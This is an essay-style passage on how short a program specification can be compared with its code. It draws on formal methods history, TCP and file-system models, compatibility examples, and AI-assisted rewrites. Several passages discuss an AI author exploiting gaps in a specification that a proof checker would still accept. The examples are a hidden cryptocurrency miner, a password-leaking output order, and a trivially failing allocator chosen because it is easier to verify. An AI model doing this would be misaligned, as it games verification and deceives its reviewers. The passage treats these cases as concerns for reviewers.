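For a specification to be sufficient in Wayne's sense, the customer must be satisfied with any implementation "within reason", which Wayne explains as a good-faith attempt at a reasonable program. This excludes a converter that also mines cryptocurrency. The definition of an adequate specification has no such exclusion.

When a person writes the code, the exception matters little. Topos Institute's *Trustworthy Reification* (2023) compares a specification to a recipe, which is practical only because the customer trusts the cook to follow it in keeping with the customer's values and context. A developer who hid a cryptocurrency miner in a client's website would risk a lawsuit. The proposal to review specifications instead of code is meant to work without trusting the program's author, so a reviewer cannot assume good faith.

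People can write reusable clauses for some of what good faith covers. For example, a clause could forbid a program to use the network, write files, or run for more than a tenth of a second per request. The same clause rules out cryptocurrency mining in a unit converter, a calculator and many other small tools, so it adds little work for each program.

Other parts of good faith depend on the purpose of the program. A program may convert 1,000 miles to 1,600 or 1,609 kilometers, depending on the conversion factor, and the difference matters to a surveyor but not to someone planning a holiday. A human developer may know the customer's business or ask. A coding agent can also ask, and it often guesses well. But as Chad Fowler points out in *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (2026), an agent can settle thousands of unspecified details in seconds, and nobody will inspect most of them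 individually.

A proof checker does not help with these details, because it accepts every program that satisfies the specification. The adversarial audit in SWE-Proof, described earlier, tests specifications without assuming good faith. Some of the brevity of Wayne's sufficient specifications therefore comes from trust in the programmer. A reviewer who relies on that trust needs other evidence for it, because reading the code would bring back the work that the proposal was supposed to save.

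### The debate from 1979 to 1992

Lamport was answering De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that specifications of textbook algorithms differ in kind from those of production systems, so success with the greatest common divisor is no reason to expect success with billing. Their extreme example was the French National Railroad's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for uphill and one for downhill. They also cited an estimate that user interfaces and error messages make up over half the code of any real production system.

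The payroll example supports a high minimum length for specifications, since 3,000 unrelated rates take up as much room in a specification as in a program. It does not show how the rest of the specification would compare with the rest of the program. De Millo and colleagues also argued that a proof has value only if the specification and the program originate independently. In practice, when a program fails, people revise one with knowledge of the other. An agent that writes both, and revises both until the proof succeeds, makes them even less independent.

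In 1986 Fred Brooks divided the difficulty of software into an accidental part, which comes from tools and notations, and an essential part, which comes from the problem itself. On this view, a better notation removes only the accidental part, and a description that leaves out a system's complexity often leaves out its essence. This is plausible for payroll but not for sorting, where a fast routine is complex because of its method, which users do not need to know.

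Hayes and Jones defended specifications in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable* (1989) and warned against restricting specification languages to what a machine can run. Norbert Fuchs disputed this in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* (1992). According to his summary, they argued that a language loses expressive power if every sentence in it has to run. Programmers may also copy an executable specification's algorithm even where it is a poor choice, and running the specification may produce one particular result when several would be acceptable. They also argued that it is harder to prove that an implementation meets a specification when the two have different program structures.

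Fuchs replied by rewriting their examples in a logic language so that they would run. In such a language, the programmer states relations and the machine searches for values that satisfy them. The two clauses for sorting became a single rule, which the machine runs by generating permutations until it finds an ordered one. The greatest common divisor of *I* and *J* is a number *D* that divides both, such that no larger number does. To run this definition, Fuchs had to add an upper limit to the search, using the fact that no divisor of *I* is larger than *I*.

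The executable versions are nearly the same length as the originals, so for these examples a complete specification is almost a program. But the program works by search, which is often too slow to be practical. To find the integer square root of 10^30, Fuchs's version tries every number up to 10^15, while repeatedly halving the range of candidates takes about 100 steps. Fuchs did not regard executable specifications as implementations, because an implementation also has to use resources well. His results support Gonzalez's slogan only for people who would accept the slow program.

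One of Hayes and Jones's examples required the computed square root of *x* to lie within 0.01 of a real number whose square is *x*. It did not run, because no machine can try the real numbers one by one. Fuchs answered that specifications ought to show how to construct what they require. Later progress has partly supported his view. In 2009, *Agile Specifications* suggested that twenty years of advances might make it possible to run ordinary code and declarative specifications together.

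Fuchs largely agreed with the critics of 1979 about user interfaces. He wrote that interfaces often account for much of a system's functionality and need very detailed specifications unless the language supplies powerful ready-made operations for input and output.

### What a specification can express and a program cannot

Hayes and Jones's examples show where the savings come from. *Quantifiers*, the phrases "for every" and "there is", let a short sentence cover infinitely many cases. "No larger number divides both" is such a sentence. A program that checked it literally would never finish, which is why Fuchs needed the upper limit.

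A specification can also define an operation through its *inverse*, the operation that undoes it. For example, the integer square root of *I* is the number *R* for which R^2 ≤ I < (R+1)^2, a definition that requires only multiplication. Hayes and Jones also defined the difference between two files this way. Given a specification of how a list of deletions and additions changes a file, the difference is any list that turns one file into the other. If the old file has two identical lines and the new one has only one of them, deleting either line will do. Fuchs took his specification of updating, ran it backwards on this case, and got both answers, plus three that delete both lines and add one back.

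Requirements joined by "and" can stay separate in a specification, but often not in a program. A reader of a sorting specification can check the requirement that the output be ordered without thinking about the requirement that it be a permutation of the input, but a programmer can't write a routine for each and sort by running both. *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?* gives a practical example. Lamport's program for laying out formulas had to align them as the user intended. He specified this with six rules, which he found much easier to understand and debug than the 850 lines of code. But he warns that the consequences of a set of rules are hard to see, and he had to add statements to the code to report which rules applied. The rules also relied on terms that he defined separately, so the whole specification was longer than six sentences.

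Finally, a specification can leave out the method. Fowler's example is the requirement that decoding an encoded value returns the original, which programs can meet with entirely different data formats. A specification can also leave part of the result open. One that requires only that records be ordered by key allows both insertion sort and quicksort, although insertion sort keeps records with the same key in their original order and quicksort may not.

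### A compression program

Compression benefits from all of these features. Take a simple format in which a compressed file is a list of counts and letters, so that `5a3b` stands for `aaaaabbb`. The decompressor reads a count and a letter, writes the letter that many times, and repeats. For files made up of letters, the main requirement on the compressor is

`for all x: decompress(compress(x)) = x`

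This allows the compressor to turn `aaaaabbb` into `1a1a1a1a1a1b1b1b`, which is twice as long as the original. A further clause excludes such waste:

`for all x, y: if decompress(y) = x then length(compress(x)) ≤ length(y)`

In other words, no shorter compressed file gives back the same original. Requiring the output to be shorter than the input would be a mistake because, by the counting argument, no compressor can shorten every file.

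So far the specification is no shorter than a program that counts repeated letters. But suppose the format also allows an instruction such as "go back 20 characters and copy 12". The decompressor grows by a line or two and neither clause changes, but the compressor now has to find repeated passages and choose among overlapping ones. Fuchs's approach still yields a short program, which tries all possible compressed files in order of length, but it would be too slow for any file of realistic size. A usable compressor needs a faster method, which a reader of the specification can ignore.

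In practice, finding the shortest file may take too long, so the customer might instead set a size limit for some sample files and a time limit. These requirements are also short, but most of the remaining text defines the decompressor, and that part is no shorter than a program. If other people's programs must read the files, the specification has to define what every compressed file means, and a slow, clear decompressor is a natural way to do that. The specification can leave the format open if only this program will read its files, and require only that decompression returns the original file and that the program meets the limits.

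### A discount calculation

For a shop's discounts, none of these features helps much. Suppose the shop has the following rules:

- Members get 10 percent off. Other customers get 5 percent off if the goods cost $100 or more.
- A voucher then takes off $20, provided that at least $50 remains to pay.
- The result is rounded to the nearest cent, and half a cent is rounded down.

A program for this is hardly any longer:

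```
if member:         rate = 10%
elif goods >= 100: rate = 5%
else:              rate = 0
reduced = goods * (1 - rate)
if voucher and reduced >= 50: reduced = reduced - 20
price = round_half_down(reduced)
```

Specifying the inverse would not help, because working back from the price to the goods is no simpler than calculating the price. The rules also can't be stated as separate requirements, because the 10 percent discount replaces the 5 percent discount. The order of the steps looks like method but is part of the required behavior, so the specification must include it. A member with a $20 voucher who buys goods for $240 pays $196 if the percentage comes off first, and $198 if the voucher does.

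The specification and the program still differ slightly in their arithmetic. Goods for $100.10 at 5 percent off come to exactly $95.095, which the shop rounds down to $95.09. Many programming languages store such amounts as binary approximations, and an approximation slightly above $95.095 would round up to $95.10. A specification can use exact numbers without explaining how to store them, but so can a clean implementation in a language with decimal arithmetic. Fowler accepts the general point, saying that ten lines of code may capture a financial calculation with many edge cases more faithfully than two pages of English, and that such code can be part of the specification. Adding more rules of this kind lengthens both the specification and the program, as in the tax and benefit systems covered later.

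Short statements about these rules can still help a reviewer. One is that a member should never pay more than a non-member for the same goods with the same voucher. This statement leaves almost every price open, so it cannot replace the rules. But a machine can check whether the rules satisfy it, and they do not. On goods for $52, a non-member with a voucher pays $32. A member's discount lowers the total to $46.80, which is too low for the voucher, so the member pays $14.80 more. Someone reading the rules or the program line by line could easily miss this.

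## How allowing several behaviors shortens or lengthens a specification

The discount rules set exactly one price for each purchase. In many other systems, users would accept any of several responses to the same request, and a specification can allow them all. Sometimes the specification can then leave out a whole algorithm. In other cases, describing all the acceptable behavior takes more text than describing one acceptable program.

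### Open choices, varying behavior and vague wording

MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2015), a reading for a programming course, describes a routine that finds a value in a list and returns its position. The specification assumes that the value occurs in the list, and requires only that the returned position contain it. If the list is 7, 3, 7 and the value is 7, the first and third positions are both correct. One program searches from the front and another from the back, but each returns the same position every time it is given the same list and value. The specification leaves the choice of position to the implementer, who makes it once, when writing the code.

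A loose specification is different from *nondeterminism at run time*, which means that a program can respond differently to the same input on different occasions, for example because it uses random numbers or because its behavior depends on the timing of other processes. A program that randomly chooses which end of the list to search from also satisfies the specification. So a loose specification allows nondeterministic programs but doesn't require them.

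Vagueness is a defect in the wording. The same reading criticizes the specification "opens a file named filename", which leaves out whether the file is for reading or writing and whether the routine creates a missing file. Two people could disagree about whether a given program satisfies this sentence, but not about whether one satisfies the specification of the lookup routine, because it is easy to check whether a position contains a 7. A rigorous specification need not be tight, though *Engineering with Logic*, by Bishop, Fairbairn and colleagues, says people often assume it must be. Their specification of TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email as reliable streams of bytes, is entirely mathematical yet allows a wide range of behavior.

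### States and transitions

People often write a loose specification of a system that runs over time as a *labelled transition system*. It has a set of states, one or more of them starting states, and a set of labels, which mostly stand for events an observer can see. It also has a relation, which is a set of triples (*s*, *l*, *s'*). Each triple means that the system may go from state *s* to state *s'* with event *l*.

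Take a lock that only one program can hold at a time. It has two states, free and held, and starts out free. Three triples specify it:

```
(free, acquire: granted, held)
(held, acquire: refused, held)
(held, release,          free)
```

A test oracle can check a recorded sequence of events against these triples. It accepts "granted, refused, release" but rejects "granted, granted", because the lock is held after the first event and no triple allows a request to be granted while the lock is held.

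This specification is tight, since each state allows one response to each request. A fourth triple makes it loose:

```
(free, acquire: refused, free)
```

Allowing a free lock to also refuse a request makes the specification one line longer, but many more programs then satisfy it. One such program might refuse a request whenever an interrupt arrives at certain moments. A tight specification of that lock would have to describe the interrupts, while the loose one only has to allow refusal.

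### Leaving out a policy

A memory allocator gives programs blocks of memory on request and later takes them back. Its specification can be very short: a request for *n* bytes either fails or returns a block of at least *n* bytes that overlaps no block in use. An actual allocator also needs a policy for choosing blocks and for merging neighboring free ones. It might use the first free block that is large enough, or the smallest such block, or keep separate lists for different sizes. A specification that allowed only one behavior would have to determine the address returned after every possible history of requests, so it would have to include the policy. The short specification leaves the policy out because users don't care which addresses they get.

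Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel, with proofs written largely by AI agents. Their specification allowed the page allocator either to return a fresh page of memory or to fail. An allocator that always failed would satisfy this requirement, but some parts of the kernel need a guarantee that allocation will succeed, so the specification also had to track the number of free pages. Specifying that count still takes much less text than specifying an allocation policy.

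Their main theorem is similarly loose. If a user types `echo hello world`, the theorem allows the system to print "hello world" or one of several errors, but doesn't require it to print anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does print, an easy test that makes up for this gap in the theorem.

Looseness can also remove the order in which a program does things. Ridge, Sheets and colleagues (2015), in *SibylFS*, present a formal model of POSIX file systems that also works as a test oracle. Before a file system renames a file, it has to make several checks, and a request can fail more than one of them. A program makes the checks in some order and reports the first error it finds, and different file systems use different orders. SibylFS joins the checks with an operator called the *parallel combinator*, written `|||`. With simplified names, the rule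 for renaming is:

```
if source and target are the same: do nothing
else   check_source_and_target
   ||| check_root_directory
   ||| check_subdirectory
   ||| check_parent_directories
   ||| check_permissions
```

The combinator allows any error that any of the checks raises, but it still excludes many others. In one test, a program tried to rename an empty directory to the name of a non-empty one. The model allows two error codes in this case, one for a target that already exists and one for a directory that is not empty. SSHFS, which gives access to files on another machine, returned the error code for an operation that is not permitted, so the oracle reported a violation.

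The combinator makes the specification almost no shorter than a clean implementation, which would contain the same five checks one after another. But a reader of the specification can examine each check separately, without considering which of the 120 possible orders applies. The renaming rule leaves out only the order of the checks, which takes hardly any space in a program, whereas the allocator's specification is shorter than its code because it leaves out a method.

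### Listing a directory while it changes

The POSIX function `readdir` lists a directory by returning one entry per call. If the directory doesn't change during the listing, the rule is simply that `readdir` returns every entry exactly once, in any order. But other programs may create and delete files before the listing is complete, which makes the rule harder to state.

Under the rules Ridge and colleagues give, an entry that nobody touches after the listing begins must appear exactly once. An entry may or may not appear if, after that point, somebody adds it, deletes it before `readdir` has returned it, or deletes it and then adds it again.

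Because of the last case, the specification cannot simply compare the names recorded at the start with the current contents at each call. An entry that was deleted and restored is in both lists, just like an untouched one, but only the untouched entry has to appear. The model therefore tracks every change to the directory after the listing begins. It keeps one set of entries that `readdir` must still return and another of entries that it may return. For a directory with files a, b and c, the sets could change as follows.

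| Event | Must still appear | May appear |
|---|---|---|
| A program starts the listing | a, b, c | none |
| `readdir` returns b | a, c | none |
| Another program deletes c | a | c |
| It creates c again | a | c |
| It creates d | a | c, d |

If nothing else changes, the listing can now continue in eleven ways, because it must include a and may also include c, d or both, in any order.

A program can be much simpler than this specification. It could satisfy every rule in a few lines by copying the names when the listing starts and then returning them one at a time. In this example, it would return a and c but not d. Ridge and colleagues note that a good specification is here "conceptually more complex than any particular implementation". The rules may not be settled either, since MIT's lecture notes on *SibylFS* question whether POSIX, or actual file systems, rule out returning an entry twice.

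### Describing every acceptable program or just one

The `readdir` model is complicated because it has to accept every listing that a correct file system might produce. It needs this range because Ridge and colleagues used SibylFS to test about 40 combinations of operating system and file system. Bishop and colleagues call such a range of behavior an *envelope*. An envelope has to allow everything that each implementation it covers does, and the developers of those implementations made their choices independently.

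Someone who wants just one new file system could use a shorter rule: return the names that were present when the listing started, in alphabetical order. This rule would be useless for testing existing file systems, since it would reject many that work correctly. But it may well be adequate for specifying the new one, because an adequate specification does not have to allow every acceptable program.

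The team can use whichever is shorter, the loose rule (as with the allocator) or the tight one (as with `readdir`). Having the option of a loose rule can therefore lower the length floor but never raise it, and a long description of an envelope is not by itself evidence that the floor is high.

A file system that followed the short rule would have to copy and sort a directory of a million names before returning the first one. Other systems can't have a tight rule because part of the variation comes from outside the program. TCP's behavior depends on timers and on how the operating system schedules its work, and some of its choices are deliberately random.

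Envelopes are also hard to avoid when a program depends on software that somebody else wrote. Suppose an AI system writes a backup program that must run on several existing file systems. A proof about the program needs assumptions about what `readdir` does. If the proof assumes that `readdir` returns entries in alphabetical order, it doesn't apply to file systems that use another order. The program's own specification may be short, but a reviewer also has to trust a description that covers all the file systems.

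### Checking choices that nobody can see

If a specification allows only one correct behavior, a tester can run a simple reference program alongside the real one and compare their outputs. This doesn't work when the specification allows several behaviors, because an output that differs from the reference program's may also be correct. The oracle, which checks whether outputs are correct, instead has to keep track of every state the system could be in.

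Suppose the lock from the earlier example may also expire silently. After the lock grants a request, an observer cannot tell whether the lock is still held, so the oracle keeps both possible states in its set. If the lock then grants another request, it must have expired in between. The oracle rejects a sequence of events only when its set of possible states is empty.

This is easy with two states, but TCP makes hidden choices among a great many values. For example, the specification by Bishop and colleagues lets a new connection start numbering its data at any number. The clause allowing this is very short, but such a choice may affect visible behavior only many steps later. The oracle cannot list all the possibilities, so it stores them as formulas about unknown values, simplifies the formulas as new events arrive, and goes back to try another explanation when one fails.

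Ridge and colleagues report that checking about 1,000 recorded sequences of TCP events this way took 2,500 hours of processor time. SibylFS checks 20,000 sequences of file-system events in about a minute on a four-core machine, which is around six orders of magnitude faster per sequence. Ridge and colleagues warn that the two tasks are not directly comparable, although the specifications and the recorded sequences are similar in size and character. Bishop and colleagues report that a later version of the TCP checker took about one fifteenth of the time on average, because of faster hardware and a better proof assistant.

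SibylFS is fast mainly because its model is designed so that choices rarely stay hidden for long. When a program asks to read 100 bytes, for example, a file system may return fewer. The model lists every possible number of bytes, and the next recorded event shows which one occurred. Bishop and colleagues recommend designing new protocols so that implementations expose their internal choices, which would allow much simpler oracles.

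They contrast TCP with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. TLS has few hidden choices, and later messages reveal them. The developers of nqsb-TLS, a TLS implementation, could therefore use its code as the specification too. This implementation runs at 75 to 85 percent of the speed of OpenSSL, a widely used one. Checking is easy here, but reviewing the specification means reading the program.

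Hidden choices are less of a problem for a machine-checked proof than for a test, because the proof refers to the code that makes them, while a tester has to infer them from the program's external behavior. But a proof cannot show that the specification describes the existing systems a program must work with, so somebody still has to compare the specification with recorded behavior, as both of these projects did.

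### When the allowed choices are unsafe together

TCP splits a stream of data into segments and numbers the bytes. Two segments can overlap and contain different values for the same byte. Suppose one segment has "cat" for bytes 1 to 3 and another has "rds" for bytes 3 to 5. Byte 3 could be "t" or "r", so the stream could read "catds" or "cards". Bishop and colleagues expected implementations to differ in how they handle this, and their specification allows any reasonable way of reassembling the segments.

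They also call this freedom arguably poor protocol design. A firewall might assemble the segments one way, find the result harmless and let them through, while the receiving computer assembles them the other way and gets data that the firewall never examined. The firewall then fails to protect the computer, even though both follow the specification.

The looseness doesn't shorten the specification, either. Defining every valid way to combine the segments takes a formula with what Bishop and colleagues call "two gruesome set-comprehensions", and they had to restate the formula before their checker could use it efficiently. For a new protocol, a rule such as "keep the byte that arrived first" would be shorter. It would also be safer, as long as the firewall sees the segments in the same order as the receiver.

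### Confidentiality and refinement

Looseness creates another security problem, even with a single program. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) illustrates it with a hidden variable *h* and a public variable *l*. Suppose each is 0 or 1, and the specification allows the program to set *l* to either value. A program that copies *h* into *l* is a valid refinement because it produces only values the specification allows, but anyone who can see *l* then learns the value of *h*.

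Refinement preserves any requirement that one can check by looking at a single run, such as "*l* is 0 or 1". Checking confidentiality requires comparing runs, because an outsider should see no difference when only the secret changes. Removing some of the allowed runs can make the output depend on the secret when it did not before. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces this observation, usually called the *refinement paradox*, to work by Jacob in 1989. The problem comes from leaving the choice to the implementer, not from randomness as such. If the specification instead requires a fair coin toss to determine *l*, copying the secret *h* into *l* is no longer a valid refinement.

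*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) shows how a malicious developer could use the freedom a specification leaves. In its example, a login system has an operation that lists the existing accounts. The specification fixes which accounts the list must contain but not their order. The developer can make the order depend on a stored password and still deliver a valid proof that the program meets its specification.

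Requiring alphabetical order would close this leak with a few words. Jaeger and Hardin think it is impractical to fix every output this way, partly because most of the specification languages they discuss cannot express that a specification is complete. They also consider a looser clause that lets the list depend only on the set of accounts. This leaves the order open but stops the password from influencing it. The time the operation takes could still depend on the password, because neither clause covers time.

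The developers of the verified microkernel seL4 wanted to prove that it does not leak information between programs that should be isolated from each other. *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, defines this property so that it survives refinement. As a result, the specification may not leave open any choice whose result a program can see. The team had proved confidentiality for 98 percent of the functions in the kernel's abstract specification. The remaining functions left out details that could carry secrets, so the team had to make them more concrete.

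One such detail was scheduling, the decision about which program runs next. Trustworthy Systems' project page, *Verified information flow security*, reports that the original scheduler's decisions leaked information. The team replaced it with a scheduler that gives each group of programs fixed time slots, and finished the proof in 2013. A separate deterministic specification would have duplicated about 98 percent of the existing one. This suggests that only a small part of the text contained the looseness that caused trouble, although the new parts may be longer than the ones they replaced.

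Another approach leaves the specification loose and makes the definition of refinement stricter. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes one such definition. If a step of the program lets an observer tell two states apart, some step of the specification must too. The definition can be written once and applied to many programs, so it adds little to each specification.

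### What an AI author may do with an open choice

As with the unit converter, a proof checker accepts whatever an AI system does where the specification leaves a choice open. This can cause trouble even if the system isn't malicious. An allocator that always fails is much easier to verify than one that manages memory, so a system that searches for any program with a valid proof might well find the failing allocator first.

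*Preconditions* leave even more open. A precondition is an assumption about the input, such as that a value occurs in the list. It shortens a specification because the text does not have to cover other inputs. Jaeger and Hardin give the example of an operation that reads a file, with the precondition that the file exists. If another program calls the operation with the name of a missing file, the specification allows any behavior, even creating new files, although it appears to describe only reading.

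The fix is to replace the precondition with a test and add a line such as "otherwise, change nothing". This makes the specification slightly longer but safer. The fault in the shorter version is harder for a reviewer to find because it is a missing line.

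## How compatibility with existing users adds to required behavior

Users can come to depend on behavior that a specification leaves open. The lookup routine described earlier is allowed to return any position that holds the value. Suppose it searches from the front, and a payroll program uses it to find an employee's earliest contract. A new version that searches from the back would still meet the specification, but the payroll program would pick the wrong contract. For the payroll program's owners, returning the first position has become a requirement, although nobody wrote it down.

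Hyrum Wright noticed this pattern at Google while replacing low-level software that many other programs used. *Hyrum's law*, which he published on a website of that name, holds that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the interface's contract guarantees. In Wright's example, users come to expect a certain level of performance from an interface whose contract doesn't guarantee any.

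The law is based on an engineer's observation rather than measurement, and "all" is probably too strong, since programmers often change the visible behavior of popular systems without getting complaints. But some undocumented behavior is required and nobody has a list of it, which is enough to affect the length of specifications.

### What clients assume

The programs that use a system are its *clients*. If client *i* works only when the system has property A_i, then a replacement that serves all *n* clients has to satisfy

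`A_1 and A_2 and ... and A_n`

Each new client can remove programs from the acceptable set but can't add any. A specification that is adequate for all the clients is therefore also adequate for any smaller group of them, so adding a client can raise the minimum specification length but can't lower it. By the upper bound derived earlier, this minimum exceeds the length of the shortest program that works for every client by at most a constant.

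A *de facto standard* is the behavior that existing implementations show and users rely on, whether or not it matches the written standard. Bishop and colleagues distinguish two kinds. The first is the full range of behavior across existing implementations, which matters to someone writing a new client. The second is the combined set of assumptions that existing clients make, which matters to someone writing a new implementation.

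Suppose one calendar service lists a day's appointments by starting time and another lists them in the order people entered them. A new client of both services has to handle either order, so new implementations increase the variation that clients must support. New clients, in turn, limit the choices left to the next implementer. If an existing client displays the first item as "next appointment", a third service has to sort by starting time to work with that client.

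Clients' assumptions are hard to find because they are scattered through other people's code. Bishop and colleagues suggest testing clients against an implementation that can show any behavior the specification allows, perhaps choosing at random, so that a client that relies on one particular choice eventually fails. The designers of the Go language did something similar with maps, which store values under keys. A loop over a map visits the entries in an unpredictable order, so programmers soon discover code that depends on a fixed order.

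In version 3.6, Python's main implementation began to keep dictionary entries in insertion order, as a side effect of a more compact memory layout. Python's developers made this order part of the language in version 3.7. This added only a sentence to the specification, but every other implementation of Python now has to keep the order too.

### Linux, HTML and Excel

The developers of the Linux kernel have a rule against breaking user programs. In December 2012, a change to the kernel's video code made one request return a different error code, and some desktop programs began to misbehave. The maintainer of the video code suspected a fault in one of those programs. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied angrily on the developers' mailing list that a change that breaks user programs is a bug in the kernel. He has also written that the rule never forbade all changes in behavior, since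 then nobody could change anything. The rule protects only the behavior that somebody's program needs, but the kernel must satisfy the assumptions of all those programs at once.

The compatibility rule can be stated in one sentence, but applying it adds text elsewhere. In 2011 the Linux kernel's version number went from 2.6.39 to 3.0, and some programs could not handle a number that didn't begin with 2.6. The developers added a setting called UNAME26, which makes Linux 3.1 report its version as 2.6.41. The Linux manual describes this setting in about two sentences, which nobody could derive from the purpose of an operating system.

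The text that HTML gained is far longer. HTML 4.01, the 1999 version of the language for web pages, did not define in general how browsers should handle errors. Many pages contained errors, so browser makers studied how their rivals displayed them and imitated the results. The current standard, which a group founded by browser makers maintains, defines a result for every possible input. One of its examples is

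`<p>1<b>2<i>3</b>4</i>5</p>`

Here `<b>` starts bold text and `<i>` starts italics. The bold text ends before the italics that started inside it, although the elements are supposed to nest. Under the standard, 3 is bold and italic, while 4 is only italic, and the parser has to create a second italic element to hold it. The procedure for this has about twenty steps and stops after eight rounds of its main loop. It is one small part of a parser that has 80 states just for splitting the text into tags and characters.

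The HTML standard lets a browser stop at the first error in a page instead of recovering. A browser that did so would conform but fail on a great many existing pages, so an adequate specification has to include the recovery rules. However, existing pages did not determine every detail of those rules. In 2002, Ian Hickson, who later edited the standard, compared browsers and found that they built different structures from the same badly nested tags. Page authors could not rely on any one result where browsers disagreed, so the standard's writers had some freedom to choose a simple rule.

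Excel stores a date as a number of days, with January 1, 1900 as day 1. It counts a February 29, 1900, which never existed, because 1900 was not a leap year. Microsoft's support article on the error traces it to an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, whose files Excel had to share. Without the error, day *n* would simply be *n* days after December 31, 1899. With it, the rule is:

```
n from 1 to 59:   n days after December 31, 1899
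n = 60:           February 29, 1900
n from 61 up:     n days after December 30, 1899
```

Office Open XML, a standard for Excel's files that Ecma International published in 2006, requires programs to treat 1900 as a leap year "for legacy reasons". It also requires the function for the day of the week to be one day off for dates before March 1900. The error began as a simplification in Lotus 1-2-3, which covered the years 1900 to 2099. Treating 1900 as a leap year made every fourth year in that range a leap year. Excel goes up to the year 9999, so it needs both the full calendar rule and an exception for 1900.

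In all three cases, the compatibility requirement makes both the specification and the program longer. A clean implementation of Excel's dates needs the same three lines, and a clean HTML parser must follow the standard's steps or equivalent ones. In this respect, compatibility rules are like the rows of the insurer's arbitrary decision table.

### Growth of code in ext4

Old systems also accumulate code for other reasons. In *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025) classified all 3,157 changes made to ext4, a widely used Linux file system, from 2005 to 2025. Bug fixes and maintenance made up 82.4 percent of the changes. New features made up only 5.1 percent, but accounted for 18.4 percent of the changed lines.

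These figures measure growth and change in the code, so they do not show how much the required behavior grew. Liu and colleagues define maintenance as reorganizing code or improving documentation without changing what the code does, so maintenance by their definition adds no requirements. A bug fix usually brings the program closer to behavior that users already expected.

Their case study is a feature called fast commit, which speeds up `fsync`, the call a program uses to ask the system to put a file's data safely on disk. The first nine changes added over 4,000 lines, and 55 bug fixes and 24 maintenance changes followed. One fix added a cleanup step that the code had skipped after an error. A program that calls `fsync` still gets the same guarantee as before, but the call finishes faster. The size of a mature system's code is therefore weak evidence about the length of its shortest adequate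 specification.

### Rewrites that use the old program as the specification

A team rewriting a program in another language can avoid writing down the clients' assumptions by requiring the new program to behave like the old one. *What's in a codebase?* calls the code "the most faithful spec of the product" because users and engineers deal with it every day, and says this is the basic reason behind Joel Spolsky's 2000 argument against rewriting codebases. Spolsky wrote that odd-looking lines in old code are often fixes for bugs that took weeks of real use to discover.

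AI agents have greatly reduced the effort such rewrites take. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, and the new version passed every test 11 days after the work began.

Sumner used tests and code review to judge whether the new version of Bun was equivalent to the Zig original. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, which is not the language of either version, so they could run unchanged on the new one. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. The team did not skip or delete any tests. Separate instances of Claude also reviewed the new code for faults and for departures from the original, and Sumner read much of it side by side with the Zig code.

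The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. They include the following:

- Some text files use two bytes per character. If such a file had an odd number of bytes, the old version ignored the last one and the new version crashed.
- The old version could store about 8.4 million long file names. A temporary value left in the new code lowered the limit to 270,272, and real projects exceeded it.
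- Zig's `assert` always carries out the operation it checks, but the Rust counterpart that Claude chose drops the operation from release builds. A development server then failed to update some pages.

An adequate specification of Bun would have needed a line about the odd byte and another about the number of file names, and the tests covered neither. Trying to prove that the two programs behave alike would have exposed all three faults, if the proof had to cover release builds and these limits.

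Requiring the Rust version to behave exactly like the Zig version would also have been too strict, because it would have preserved bugs. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the first Rust version fixes. In one, every call to a packaging function leaked about 3 megabytes of memory. Some of the tests were too strict as well. One required an error for data nested 25,000 levels deep, to make sure that Bun didn't crash. The Rust version used less memory for nested data and read the file without an error, so the test failed. Somebody had to work out which behaviors in the old program and its tests users needed and which were accidental.

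GitHub replaced the software that runs its coding agent gradually. The new version has 800,000 lines of production Rust, according to Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the port from TypeScript took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes, with automated tests and human review. New and old parts worked together while GitHub kept shipping releases, so users could expose differences that the tests missed. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) notes that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for text, but that sum does not include the time people spent reviewing.

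A team replacing a live service can also compare the new version with the old one. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes moving the interface that customers' programs use to reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. But users of live systems often rely on quirks that no test covers, so the team checked the new version against the existing Python one, while groups of Claude agents tracked down and fixed differences. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that this stage took months.

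For a reviewer, "behave as the old program does" can be a very short specification, because in a rewrite, years of use can take the place of reading the old program. In the terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the relevant quantity is

`K(x | y)`

the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when it is given *y*. If *y* is the old program, describing its behavior takes only a constant number of bits. The reviewer then needs to read only the exceptions, such as "except that packaging must release its memory afterwards". But experience covers only the inputs that have occurred. If the old program has a security hole that nobody has found, a proof of equivalence guarantees that the new one has it too.

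### Whether a new design can drop the old requirements

Nobody designing a spreadsheet today would include a February 29 in 1900. This kind of complexity arguably comes from a system's history rather than from the problem the system solves. In Brooks's terms, it looks accidental, and a new design could leave it out.

The minimum length of a specification depends on whom the system has to satisfy as well as on the task. People with decades of spreadsheets won't accept a program that shifts their dates by a day, so a specification that serves them must include any exception needed to preserve those dates. People with no old files don't need that exception, so the minimum can be much lower for a program that serves only new users. A team can lower the minimum by choosing to stop supporting some users.

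Dropping compatibility reduces required behavior only if the old users leave. In the 2000s, the World Wide Web Consortium promoted XHTML, a stricter form of HTML based on XML. An XML parser has to stop normal processing at the first serious error, so the standard needs no recovery rules. But the existing pages did not disappear, and the consortium closed its XHTML 2 working group around the end of 2009. Browsers still support XHTML, so their makers maintain a strict parser as well as the error-tolerant one for HTML.

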